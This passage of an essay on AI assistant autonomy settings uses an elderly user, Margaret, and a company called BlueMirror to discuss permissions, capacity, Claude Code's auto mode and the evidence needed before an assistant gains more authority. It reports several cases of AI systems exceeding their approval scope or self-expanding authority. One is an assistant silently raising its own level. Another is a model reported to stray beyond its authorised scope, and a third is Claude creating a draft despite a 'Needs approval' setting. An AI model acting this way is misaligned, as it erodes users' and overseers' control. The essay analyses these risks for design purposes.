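A separate rule in the Model Spec reduces this problem by requiring the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the October 2026 version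 keeps this rule. The 2025 text allows either "the original user or developer" to approve a wider scope, but for Margaret, approval should come from whoever set the limit that the assistant has reached.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. That may be true when users can easily switch apps, but it is much less convincing when a home care agency chooses the assistant its client uses.

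Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also distinguishes three parties, which it calls principals: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic describes the guidance as heuristics for weighing helpfulness across the three, and wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

Both documents state intentions. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A designer who needs a limit to hold has to enforce it in software outside the model.

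Administrator settings are one way to control who may set the level. In Anthropic's Claude Code, most users can choose "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. A company's administrator can use the disableAutoMode setting to remove auto mode, and defaultMode to set the mode in which sessions start. Administrators can also list actions that the check must never approve, even when an employee requests them. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used administrator settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

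Anthropic, as the developer, also applies the lowest-limit rule by lowering some permissions that users have already granted. Some programmers have written broad rules that would let the agent run almost any code. Auto mode suspends those rules, since they would bypass the check, but leaves narrower rules in force. It restores the broad rules when the programmer leaves the mode.

### Changing the default

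A developer can also raise the level for many people at once without overriding anyone's choice. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It notified users who had never chosen a mode and switched them to auto mode. Users who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Defaults set by Team administrators did not change.

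On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same plans. In August it had planned to change the default for Enterprise customers within about a month. It had still not made that change when it published the October notice, in which it promised to email administrators first.

Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. In its study with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped very few. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users had picked their own modes, the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode. Even so, the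 evidence suggests that in coding, a mode with fewer questions can also be safer.

The published figures cover only Claude Code, though, so they don't show how well the check would catch a wrong payment or an email to the wrong person in the other apps. And some people never chose a mode because they were content to approve each action.

If the developer of an assistant like Margaret's raises the default level, the new default should apply only to new customers. Existing customers, including those who never changed the setting, should keep their current level until they accept the new one. The assistant already treats Margaret's silence as a refusal when it asks about a single payment, so it would be odd to treat her silence as consent to every future payment. If the developer discovers a danger, it can lower the default without waiting for customers to agree, but it should tell them which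 tasks the assistant will stop doing.

### When the user's capacity changes

All of this assumes Margaret can decide for herself. In one of BlueMirror's documents, she can no longer remember setting her healthcare level, which she did three years ago when her memory was sharp.

BlueMirror uses the permissions a user chose while she had capacity as the baseline. If her capacity is reduced, she may keep or narrow those permissions but not widen them, because widening them requires enough capacity for that particular decision. This protects her if a caller tries to persuade her, on a bad day, to let the assistant send money without asking.

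The rule needs a precise definition of widening. Suppose Margaret chose 0.6 for healthcare when she was well. On a confused evening she turns it down to 0.2, and a week later she wants 0.6 back. If that counts as widening, any bad evening can lower the level but none can restore it, and over time the assistant will do less and less for her. To avoid this, the designer can store u*, the last level she chose with full capacity, and let her move freely below it:

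0 ≤ u ≤ u*

Narrowing can also do harm, for instance if she tells the assistant to stop ordering her heart medicine. The assistant should still obey. Otherwise it would be overriding her refusal based on its own estimate of her mental state, which BlueMirror admits isn't a clinical diagnosis. But it can raise the matter again on a morning when she is thinking more clearly, and tell someone she has chosen for the purpose.

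The same estimate determines whether she may widen a permission, so a mistake could stop her from letting the assistant buy cinema tickets when she is just tired or has a cold. Such a refusal should come with a reason and a way to challenge it, such as trying again the next day or asking a person to review it.

BlueMirror's documents disagree about what the assistant does on a bad day.

| Document | What happens to the level | What happens to the questions |
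|---|---|---|
| *The Human Agency Scale* | Falls automatically, with no label | The assistant seems to need "a little more" from her |
| *Mixed Agency* | Doesn't fall automatically; a change needs the caregiver's input | Not stated |
| *The Escalation Hierarchy* | Thresholds for asking adjust continuously | Fewer and simpler |
| *Cognitive Capacity and Consent* | Her 0.6 setting stays, and the assistant applies it more carefully | Simpler language and clearer options |

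The designer can't simply lower the user's autonomy level on bad days and also tell the assistant to ask her less. Suppose her healthcare level is 0.6, so the assistant orders medication refills and tells her afterwards. On a bad day the level falls to 0.4, and the assistant now has to ask her before ordering. She gets an extra question when she is least able to answer it. If the assistant also follows the instruction to ask her less, it may neither ask nor order, leaving her without tablets.

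The argument for asking less is stronger. BlueMirror points out that someone who faces ten decisions on a difficult day may approve everything just to make the questions stop. So the assistant should keep doing the routine things she approved when she was well, postpone new decisions that can wait until a better day, and take urgent ones to whoever has the authority to make them. None of this requires lowering the autonomy level.

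Margaret can't object to an adjustment she doesn't know about, but few people would want a message every evening saying they seem confused. The assistant could explain during setup that it will adjust in this way, ask how she wants to be told about adjustments, and keep a list of them that she can look at.

### Substitute decision-makers

Margaret's daughter can't widen Margaret's permissions just because they are related. BlueMirror requires a verified legal instrument to transfer authority, and its own assessment of Margaret's capacity isn't enough. The transfer covers particular domains, so authority over healthcare doesn't include authority over money. The daughter can't undo Margaret's earlier choices without documented justification. If Margaret's capacity returns, the assistant offers to give her back direct control.

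A legal representative sets u for a domain in Margaret's place, rather than adding another limit to the lowest-limit rule, so the representative may raise the level as well as lower it. The caps set by BlueMirror and the law still apply. A carer without legal authority has only the powers that Margaret gave her, such as Lauren's right to lower the money level.

By default, BlueMirror also lets a user's designated caregiver or healthcare proxy see when she has set healthcare to the highest delegation level. They might notice a mistake, but this also reveals a private choice to a relative, even when the user is capable of making it herself. She should at least know who can see the setting.

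There may also be a period when Margaret can no longer widen a permission and nobody else has the authority to. If her doctor prescribes a new tablet, the assistant may have no permission to reorder it. BlueMirror's fallback is to keep her most recent clearly expressed preference and pass the question to a human decision-maker, but there might not be one. It is much easier to ask during setup whom she would want to decide for her, and to suggest that she arrange the legal documents while she can. The documents she needs depend on where she lives.

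### Limits the user can't remove

Margaret can't switch off BlueMirror's emergency response. Its triggers include an unanswered fall, vital signs that point to an acute problem, and wandering outside a "safe zone". BlueMirror argues that a person can't assess these situations while she is in them. It accepts some false alarms, which it calls embarrassing and damaging to trust, because a missed emergency could kill Margaret. To limit false alarms, the system looks for several signals that agree.

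The case for acting is very strong when Margaret is lying on the floor and doesn't answer, but weaker for the other triggers. If she knows where she is going, leaving a mapped area doesn't by itself put her in danger, and an alert to her family would restrict her freedom to leave home. She may also have good reasons for not wanting a particular relative called. OpenAI's rule on scope conflicts with BlueMirror's because it allows no exception for actions that merely seem to be in the user's interest.

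The two rules are compatible if Margaret agrees to emergency action at the start. She could choose whom the assistant contacts, and whether it first speaks to her or rings a neighbour. The designer could keep the response to an unanswered fall permanently on, but turn on the safe zone only if she or her legal representative has asked for one. Someone who objects to the fall response can decline the product, but she has a real choice only if nobody has installed it for her.

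Other fixed limits stop the assistant from acting. Under BlueMirror's eight hard constraints, the assistant won't share health data with the user's employer even if she consents, because BlueMirror regards discrimination based on such data as a harm that individual consent can't remedy. At any autonomy level, it also won't make an irreversible financial commitment without "human confirmation", though BlueMirror's summary doesn't specify whose. One of the eight isn't really fixed. The assistant stops passing paid work to a user when her cognitive assessment indicates a risk, but she can override this if the system documents that she is aware of the risk.

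An adult should arguably be able to share her own health data with anyone she likes, and BlueMirror still allows this. The assistant helps her prepare a summary, and she sends it herself. Anthropic's strictest rules in auto mode work the same way, because a programmer can leave the mode or run the forbidden command herself. A fixed refusal restricts the user little if she can act without the assistant. Emergency action by the assistant is harder to justify, because she can't undo a call to her daughter or an ambulance's arrival.

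Limits that people set for themselves are a different case. Clubic describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT asks him one question and places the order if he confirms. That seems right for a cake, but one question wouldn't be enough for the spending limit that Margaret set after the fraudulent call, because the caller could tell her to say yes. She could choose in advance to delay any increase by a day.

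### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a legal limit of another kind. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people who do it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
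- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, assessing someone's creditworthiness, or allocating work according to an employee's behaviour. The second covers AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as some medical software. Both groups were due to come under these duties by August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

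An assistant that books appointments and orders groceries probably isn't high-risk, and Margaret lives in California anyway. If BlueMirror sold its product in Europe, the part that monitors her vital signs might count as medical software. An employer's assistant that assigned shifts according to how each person had worked would fall into the first high-risk group.

Article 14 requires that somebody can oversee the system, but it doesn't give the user or the employee a right to choose the autonomy level. In a workplace, the overseer will usually be a person the employer appoints. The article also limits how much autonomy the highest setting can allow. A setting at which people could only read a log and press an emergency stop would probably not meet the requirements for a high-risk system, because they couldn't override or reverse an individual decision.

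## Handle the assistant's proposals to change its own level

The assistant is well placed to suggest a change to its own level, though it has no claim over that level. After two years of ordering Margaret's blood pressure tablets with her approval, it could reasonably ask whether she still wants to approve each order. Her usual approval covers one bottle, but if she says yes to "Shall I order them from now on without asking?", she approves every later order, including those in months when the price or the dose has changed.

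The second question is a raise proposal, even if the number on the dial stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways in which an agent can gain authority, including higher limits, a broader range of actions and fewer approvals. In terms of permitted action sets, a change is a raise if the new set contains any action that the old one didn't:

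P(new) ⊈ P(old)

By this test, moving the spending limit from $50 to $60 is a raise. Relabelling a purchase from healthcare to shopping is also a raise if shopping has the higher level.

Proposals to raise the assistant's level need stricter rules than approval requests, partly because the assistant's maker gains when the user agrees. BlueMirror's *What the System Learns* describes personal learning as "the retention flywheel", meaning that the longer people use the assistant, the better it serves them and the less likely they are to leave. Margaret may well benefit from granting a new permission, but BlueMirror gains either way because she has another reason to stay.

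The assistant produces much of the record that the user would rely on to judge its proposal. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that test results, error rates and histories often come from the same session that would gain the authority. Even if every entry is accurate, the assistant can make the record look better by choosing a good moment to ask.

### BlueMirror's rules for earning autonomy

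BlueMirror calls its approach "earned autonomy". For the first thirty days, its assistant behaves cautiously whatever level the user has chosen. After that, the assistant gains authority through its successes, which BlueMirror counts separately for each type of action.

Thirty days is a reasonable trial for some tasks but not for others. In that time Margaret's assistant might send sixty medication reminders, place four grocery orders and order one refill, but it probably wouldn't handle her annual insurance renewal. A trial should require both a period of time and a number of successes. BlueMirror already does this for outside software agents that deal with its assistant, such as a pharmacy's. To reach the second-highest level of trust, an outside agent needs 20 successful interactions over 90 days, among other things (*Trust Tiers and What They Unlock*). It can reach the highest level only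 if the user deliberately grants it (*Trust Tiers and What They Unlock Summary*). *Mixed Agency* gives no such numbers for BlueMirror's own assistant.

It does set rules for what happens when things go wrong:

| Cause | Drop | Before the level can rise again |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failure, such as a medication error or an overdraft | Two levels | Twice the standard trial period |
| The person keeps rejecting the assistant's choices | One level | The standard trial period |
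| The person lowers the level herself | To whatever she picks | No trial period |

Treating these causes differently makes sense, since Margaret may lower the level simply because she has changed her mind. But BlueMirror doesn't apply the rules consistently. James's groceries are at LEARNED_DELEGATION, so an allergy mistake would take them down two levels to ADVISED. BlueMirror also considers a drop to ADVISED if he overrides three orders in a month for no apparent reason, although the rule for overrides is a drop of one level, to BOUNDED_DELEGATION.

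A drop of two named levels on Margaret's dial is 0.4, so a safety failure in healthcare at 0.4 would lower her setting to 0.0, where the assistant stops telling her that her tablets are running out. The floor of 0.2 that stops Lauren from cutting off her mother's information should also apply to drops after safety failures.

After a failure, which tasks have their autonomy level lowered matters more than how far it is lowered. If the assistant ignored a recorded allergy when ordering groceries, it may do the same when planning meals or booking a restaurant, so its level should drop for those tasks too. A failure should count wherever the same fault could recur, even though a success should count only for the type of action that produced it.

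### Asking openly or adjusting silently

BlueMirror gives two incompatible accounts of how the level goes up. In BlueMirror's summary of the Human Agency Scale, the assistant proposes adjustments "explicitly rather than silently", and Adusumilli describes the dial as "proposed upward by the system". In *Mixed Agency*, though, BlueMirror's assistant never asks for a higher level. When the user, James, seems comfortable, it "adjusts internally", and he finds out the next time he looks at his settings. The signs of comfort include approving recommendations without changes and "declining to review autonomous actions".

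The same passage says the system doesn't promote itself, which is hard to reconcile with adjusting internally. Adjusting internally also conflicts with Adusumilli's statement that the assistant doesn't earn autonomy through "the person's inattention", because a log of unread summaries looks the same whether a man is content with his groceries or has stopped paying attention.

An assistant that silently adjusts its own level is much worse than one that asks, even though people might tire of repeated requests and give in. If Margaret's memory starts to fail, she may review less and approve more. The assistant would take both as signs that she is comfortable, and would gain authority just as she becomes less able to notice. BlueMirror says that a system has failed her if it treats her cognitive state as authorization to take on more.

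A designer should have the assistant propose changes to its level openly and let Margaret turn these proposals off. After a refusal, the assistant could wait six months before proposing the change again.

### No level includes permission to raise it

The assistant should not be allowed to raise its own level at any setting, including 1.0. Weber and Taneja (2026) write in *The Digital Apprentice* that "The agent cannot promote itself". In their framework, a promotion requires evidence for the particular skill and a recorded human authorization, while a demotion happens automatically.

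Zhang and Zhang allow a little more. The user fixes a ceiling when she first gives permission, and evidence may then change what the agent can do below it:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The agent can't move the ceiling. It also provably can't exceed the ceiling, provided an outside monitor checks every action and judges its possible effects correctly. This guarantee doesn't cover levels below the ceiling, because the agent may have produced the evidence for them. Margaret's assistant should therefore ask her even when a raise would stay under her ceiling. At the end of the first thirty days, a notice can be enough, because she chose the level herself and the date is fixed.

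Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program changes the system. The Windows 7 version had four settings, from always notifying the user to never notifying them. At one of the middle settings, Windows didn't ask when the user changed Windows settings (Microsoft's *User Account Control UAC Quick Update*). The notification level was itself a Windows setting, so people testing the system worried that a malicious program could silently turn the warnings off.

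Microsoft was reluctant to add another prompt but agreed to in February 2009 (Prince, 2009). In *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, the company announced that any change to the UAC level would need confirmation. It also said the control panel would run in a protected process, so that other programs couldn't operate it by imitating keystrokes. Microsoft compared the setting to a password, which you can change only by entering the old one.

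The comparison applies well to an assistant, which is a program that can often press buttons itself, so the confirmation has to reach Margaret by a route the assistant can't operate. The confirmation would rarely bother her because most people change such a setting once, if at all, as one of the commenters Microsoft quoted pointed out.

### How much evidence a raise needs

Margaret also needs to know how much a good record is worth. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 - p)ⁿ, assuming that each action is independent of the others. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

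p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 successes, p is 5.8 percent, so the assistant could still be getting more than one order in twenty wrong. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent takes 299 successes. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* instead recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 90 percent confidence, 230 successes would rule out a failure rate above 1 percent.

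For many household tasks, these numbers take years to reach.

| Action | How often | Time to 50 successes | Time to 299 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminder | Twice a day | 25 days | 5 months |
| Grocery order | Weekly | About a year | Nearly 6 years |
| Refill | Monthly | Just over 4 years | 25 years |

Margaret is seventy-three, so she would be ninety-eight before her refills passed the stricter test.

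The assistant doesn't need a failure rate below 1 percent for everything, though. If Margaret would catch every mistake, asking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a mistake falls below c/L, the cost of a question divided by the loss from an unwanted action. Combining this with the rule of three gives the number of successes needed:

n ≈ 3L / c

If a question still costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $50, the assistant needs 300 successes to justify raising its level. If Margaret can cancel a wrong refill before the pharmacy fills it, the mistake costs her only $4 worth of trouble, and 24 successes are enough, or two years of monthly orders. Adding a cancellation period may therefore do more to justify a higher level than decades of successful orders.

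The calculation also assumes that the assistant doesn't choose when to start counting. Suppose it gets one action in twenty wrong, restarts its count after each failure, and proposes a raise after 50 successes in a row. It will make that proposal after about 240 actions on average. The proposal should therefore include every failure since the last change of level. One failure in 50 actions raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5.8 to 9.1 percent, and ruling out a 1 percent rate with one failure takes 473 actions.

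Some proposed systems raise an agent's level after a very short run of good results. In the simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent moves up after three consecutive high readings of a score, and one sharp drop restricts it. The simulation doesn't tie its levels to concrete permissions, so it can't show whether three readings would be enough to allow refills or payments.

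### When a success proves little

A record without failures means little if nobody would have noticed them. Suppose Margaret catches only 13.6 percent of wrong orders, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's coding study. Then 50 approvals without a correction are compatible with a failure rate as high as 43 percent, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent would take about 2,200 approvals. She may catch many more wrong orders than that, but the assistant can't tell from her approvals alone.

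Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend occasional seeded checks. For example, the assistant could show Margaret an order for the wrong strength of tablet, which the software would never send. If she approved it, her recent approvals wouldn't count towards raising the assistant's level. She should agree to such checks in advance, because otherwise the assistant would be tricking her.

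Their promotion rule has a different flaw. It requires people to correct the agent less often than they did three review periods earlier. An agent that never needed correcting can't qualify, because its corrections can't fall below zero. An agent can also meet this requirement because its reviewer gradually stops checking its work, since corrections then fall too. Their small pilot tested how the system recovers when the quality of its output falls, so it gives no evidence about promotions.

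Counting outcomes is better than counting approvals. For a refill, the assistant can check whether the tablets arrived on time and whether the pharmacy's record matches the prescription. The pharmacy has little to gain from raising the assistant's level, so its record is also more independent.

The evidence is also weaker when most cases were easy. If 48 of Margaret's 50 refills were routine and the pharmacy was out of stock for the other two, the assistant's two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent during shortages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes a similar point about an agent that practises trading with pretend money. Its results may show that it can construct a strategy, but they can't fully show how it would handle partly filled real orders or irreversible losses. The assistant's higher level should cover routine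 refills and leave shortages to Margaret.

Some evidence for raising an assistant's level is about the wrong skill. In *What the System Learns*, BlueMirror states that confidence in its model of the user's preferences lets autonomy expand. But that model covers things like tone and level of detail, so an assistant could know that Margaret prefers short answers and still order the wrong tablets.

Evidence can also go out of date. If BlueMirror replaces the underlying model, the 50 successes are evidence only about the old one. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting a coding agent if an upgrade pushes its error measures past a threshold. Zhang and Zhang add that new tools, new memories or handing work to another agent can make an old permission unsuitable. Margaret needn't reconfirm everything after each update, but the count towards the next raise in the assistant's level should start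 again.

A raise proposal that took all this into account might read:

> May I order your usual blood pressure tablets without asking first? All 24 orders in the last two years arrived on time and matched the prescription. I would still ask for your approval if there were a shortage or a new dose, because none of those orders involved either. Each order would be limited to $50, and I would message you the same day. This permission would end after a year unless you renewed it.

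### What experienced users do

People often give agents more freedom without being asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of those sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent.

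Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less generous, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of the increase may also come from auto-approval itself, because a person who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a person using auto-approval has to interrupt it.

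The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. These stops were more than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35 percent of them and seeking approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 percent. So an agent with broad permissions may still ask many questions. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and that Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

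The study can't show whether the extra trust was warranted, because it doesn't compare how often auto-approved and manually approved work went wrong. People who had bad experiences may have given up long before their 750th session, and some who stayed may just have been changing a default they never liked. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, but Claude judged the successes, and the study doesn't separate the effect of greater freedom from that of other changes over those months.

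Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. That may be true of code, but Anthropic sells coding agents and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. As Anthropic acknowledges, programmers can check an agent's work by running tests, whereas Margaret may not discover for months that she has the wrong insurance plan.

### "Don't ask again"

A "don't ask again" button lets Margaret raise the assistant's autonomy level while answering an approval request. It's badly timed, because that's when she most wants the question to go away. In BlueMirror's example, she tells the assistant to stop asking about grocery substitutions, and it starts making them without telling her. Moving the substitutions to Act and Notify would have stopped the questions and kept the notifications.

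The scope of the button is often unclear too. If Margaret presses it while looking at a store-brand pasta sauce, she might mean that sauce, all store-brand products or every substitution. The button should offer the narrowest of these, "Don't ask again about this sauce", and leave broader permissions to the settings screen. The assistant shouldn't show such a button for irreversible or expensive actions.

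If she seems confused that day, pressing the button should stop the questions for the evening but leave the assistant's permissions unchanged.

### Proposals to lower the level

The assistant doesn't need 50 failures to justify a lower level. If a pharmacist reports that the assistant ordered the wrong tablets, it should immediately go back to asking before it orders. Weber and Taneja's rule for automatic demotion could be too slow here, because it uses the rate of corrections over a whole review period to keep ordinary errors from repeatedly moving the level up and down. The assistant also has to tell Margaret which tasks now depend on her, or she may wait for a refill that nobody has ordered.

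When the problem is a matter of taste, proposing a lower autonomy level is usually better than lowering it automatically. Suppose Margaret has changed four of her last ten grocery orders. The assistant could offer to show her each order before placing it, but she may prefer to keep correcting an occasional mistake.

Automatic drops depend on somebody noticing the failure, and the assistant may not recognise its own mistakes. Margaret needs a simple way to report a problem, and reports from a pharmacy or a relative should count too. After the trial period, the assistant can propose returning to the level she had chosen, explaining what went wrong and what has changed. Otherwise, she might not realise that the level is still low.

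### Signs of growing dependence

BlueMirror proposes that the assistant notice when a person is ready to do more herself. If Margaret starts managing her own appointments, the assistant asks whether she wants it to stop managing them, and either answer is acceptable. Adusumilli also mentions a "dependency detection mechanism" but doesn't explain what it would detect.

One of BlueMirror's hard constraints forbids optimising for engagement, such as session length or how often people return, because this creates dependence. The constraint is good, but it doesn't cover dependence that comes from delegation. A woman who has handed over her bills, refills and appointments might spend two minutes a week with the assistant and be unable to manage without it.

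The company's business model makes this harder to avoid. In BlueMirror's *The Retention Flywheel*, an investor distinguishes products that become more valuable over time from those that just become harder to leave. BlueMirror's assistant seems to do both, since the company advertises the preferences the assistant learns as "non-transferable". Margaret could leave more easily if she could export her permissions, standing instructions and providers' contact details in a form that she or another assistant could use.

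It may be a sign of dependence if she no longer opens the summaries, approves every request within seconds or can't name her pharmacy. Each of these has an innocent explanation, so none justifies taking a task away from her. They also shouldn't count as reasons to raise the assistant's level, even though *Mixed Agency* treats unreviewed actions as a sign of comfort.

If she is willing, Margaret could check more directly by ordering a refill herself once or twice a year, with the pharmacy's number and the name of the tablet in front of her. If she can't do it, she can ask for help or have Lauren learn how, before a day when the assistant isn't working.

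## Enforce the setting on every action

A list of permitted actions protects Margaret only if software checks it each time the assistant acts. Suppose the assistant wants to pay her usual pharmacy $240 for a 90-day supply of a heart tablet she already takes. With a base setting of 0.7, her level for money is 0.5, which rounds down to Advisory. She also has a standing instruction that lets the assistant pay this pharmacy up to $50 per order. The payment software could apply these rules in order:

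| Step | Rule | The $240 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Read the payee, amount and purpose. If the domain is unclear, use the lowest level among the possible ones | Money: a single bill from a known pharmacy |
| 2. Look up | Find the effective level and any rule for this type of action | 0.5, Advisory, with a standing instruction up to $50 |
| 3. Apply prohibitions | Refuse anything that BlueMirror or the law forbids, whatever the level | Not forbidden if a person confirms it |
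| 4. Decide | Allow the action if a specific rule or the level permits it. Otherwise ask, and if nobody with authority answers, don't act | Ask Margaret |
| 5. Record | Save the action, the rule that decided it and the result | Saved as approved, refused or unanswered |

In the first step, the software should take the account number and the amount from the payment itself, because the assistant could describe them wrongly. Her doctor has already decided that she should take the tablets, so paying for them counts as money and not as healthcare.

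The program has to check prohibitions before permissions. If it stopped at the first permission it found, a standing instruction could allow something that BlueMirror forbids at every level. For example, the assistant may not make an irreversible financial commitment without human confirmation, and buying medicine is often irreversible because pharmacies can't take it back. Margaret's standing instruction can serve as confirmation in advance, but only up to $50, so she would have to confirm the $240 even if her money level were 0.8.

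Her approval should cover only this payee, amount and order. If the pharmacy raises the price to $260 before the payment goes out, the assistant has to ask again.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the check fails, for example because the software can't load Margaret's settings. For a payment, the software should do nothing, which engineers call failing closed. For a medication reminder, failing closed would stop the reminder, so the software should keep using the last settings it loaded.

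### Three ways to enforce a limit

The designer can write the $50 limit into the model's instructions, build it into software outside the model, or have a second model judge each action.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | A bill that looks odd in a way no rule describes | Any payment, if the model forgets or misreads the instruction |
| Fixed rule outside the model | Every payment over $50, whatever the model's reasons | A $45 payment for the wrong tablet |
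| Second model | A payment that doesn't fit what Margaret asked for | A payment she never agreed to, if the second model misreads her words |

An instruction is the easiest method to implement, and the only one that can shape the assistant's plan before it tries to act. But it depends on the model it is supposed to restrain. In Pochampally's tests, models stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when only judging one. In a related case, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September 2026. A household product shouldn't rely on instructions alone for anything that could cost Margaret a lot of money.

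Fixed rules are exact when the limit is a number or a list. They are strongest when something outside the assistant enforces them. If the assistant can only pay with a prepaid card that holds $50, a software mistake can't make it spend $240.

People tend to write fixed rules too broadly. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that many of these rules let the agent run almost any code. An equivalent rule for Margaret would be "always pay the pharmacy", which would have allowed the $240 payment.

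Rules can also contradict each other. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents fixed rules for its coding agent Codex, describes two ways to resolve this. For files, the more specific rule applies, so a user can block a folder but allow access to one folder inside it. If two rules are equally specific, the block applies. For websites, a block always overrides a permission. Margaret might need both methods. "No new payees, except this plumber" only works if the more specific rule applies, but when Lauren blocks a payee after a fraudulent call, no other rule should allow that payee again.

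A second model can judge things that rules can't express, such as whether "sort out the pharmacy" covers a $240 bill. But it will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list in advance what it will allow. The safest arrangement lets it change "allow" to "ask" but never the reverse, so its worst mistake is to let through an action that the fixed rules already allowed. The coding agents described below instead use a second model to answer approval requests in the user's place, which makes its error rate much more important.

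### What researchers have built

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research papers and systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. It classifies the systems by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces them. Some systems fall into more than one category.

| Question | Answers, with the number of systems |
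|---|---|
| How does the user state the policy? | In ordinary language (6), by choosing from fixed options (5), not at all (5), by labelling data as public or private (3), in structured rules (2), in any form, including code (1) |
| How does the system derive its rules? | It uses the user's policy exactly (9), a model predicts the policy from the request or context (7), a model translates what the user wrote (4), ordinary code translates it (2), no translation (1) |
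| How does it enforce them? | Ordinary software checks each action (12), a model writes the checking code (4), a model judges compliance (3), the user decides each time (3), outside tools check (1), the system trusts the agent to comply (1) |

An autonomy dial is a choice from fixed options that ordinary code translates into a list of permissions. Of the 21 systems, only MiniScope has both features, and it lets people change their permissions only between sessions. Margaret's assistant runs all day, so she might have to wait a long time to change hers.

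Of the 21 systems the researchers examined, only six clearly let users edit or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six, including MiniScope, allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's decisions to allow or deny an action but don't let her undo what they have learned. Being unable to revoke permissions is a serious gap for an autonomy dial, which users must be able to turn down.

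Michael and Roesner also looked for systems that require little effort from the user, use formally precise rules, and enforce those rules without relying on a model's judgment. Each quality appears in about half of the systems, but none has all three.

They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. These products were generally better at letting people change permissions, with some exceptions. Once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

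The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The products change quickly and their code is closed, so these findings may no longer hold. A draft is fairly harmless, but if Margaret chooses "Needs approval" for payments, she should be able to assume that she will be the one who approves them. Developers can run into a similar problem in one of Anthropic's programming kits. They can mark a tool "always_ask", but in auto mode Claude Code can approve the tool's calls before the developer's own approval step runs.

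### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a middle setting between asking a programmer about most actions and asking about none. It began as an optional research preview for one group of customers, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that only read or search, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, go ahead without review.
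- Edits to files inside the current project also go ahead, because the programmer can see and reverse them later.
- A second model judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The second model works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it reasons through the same action again before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

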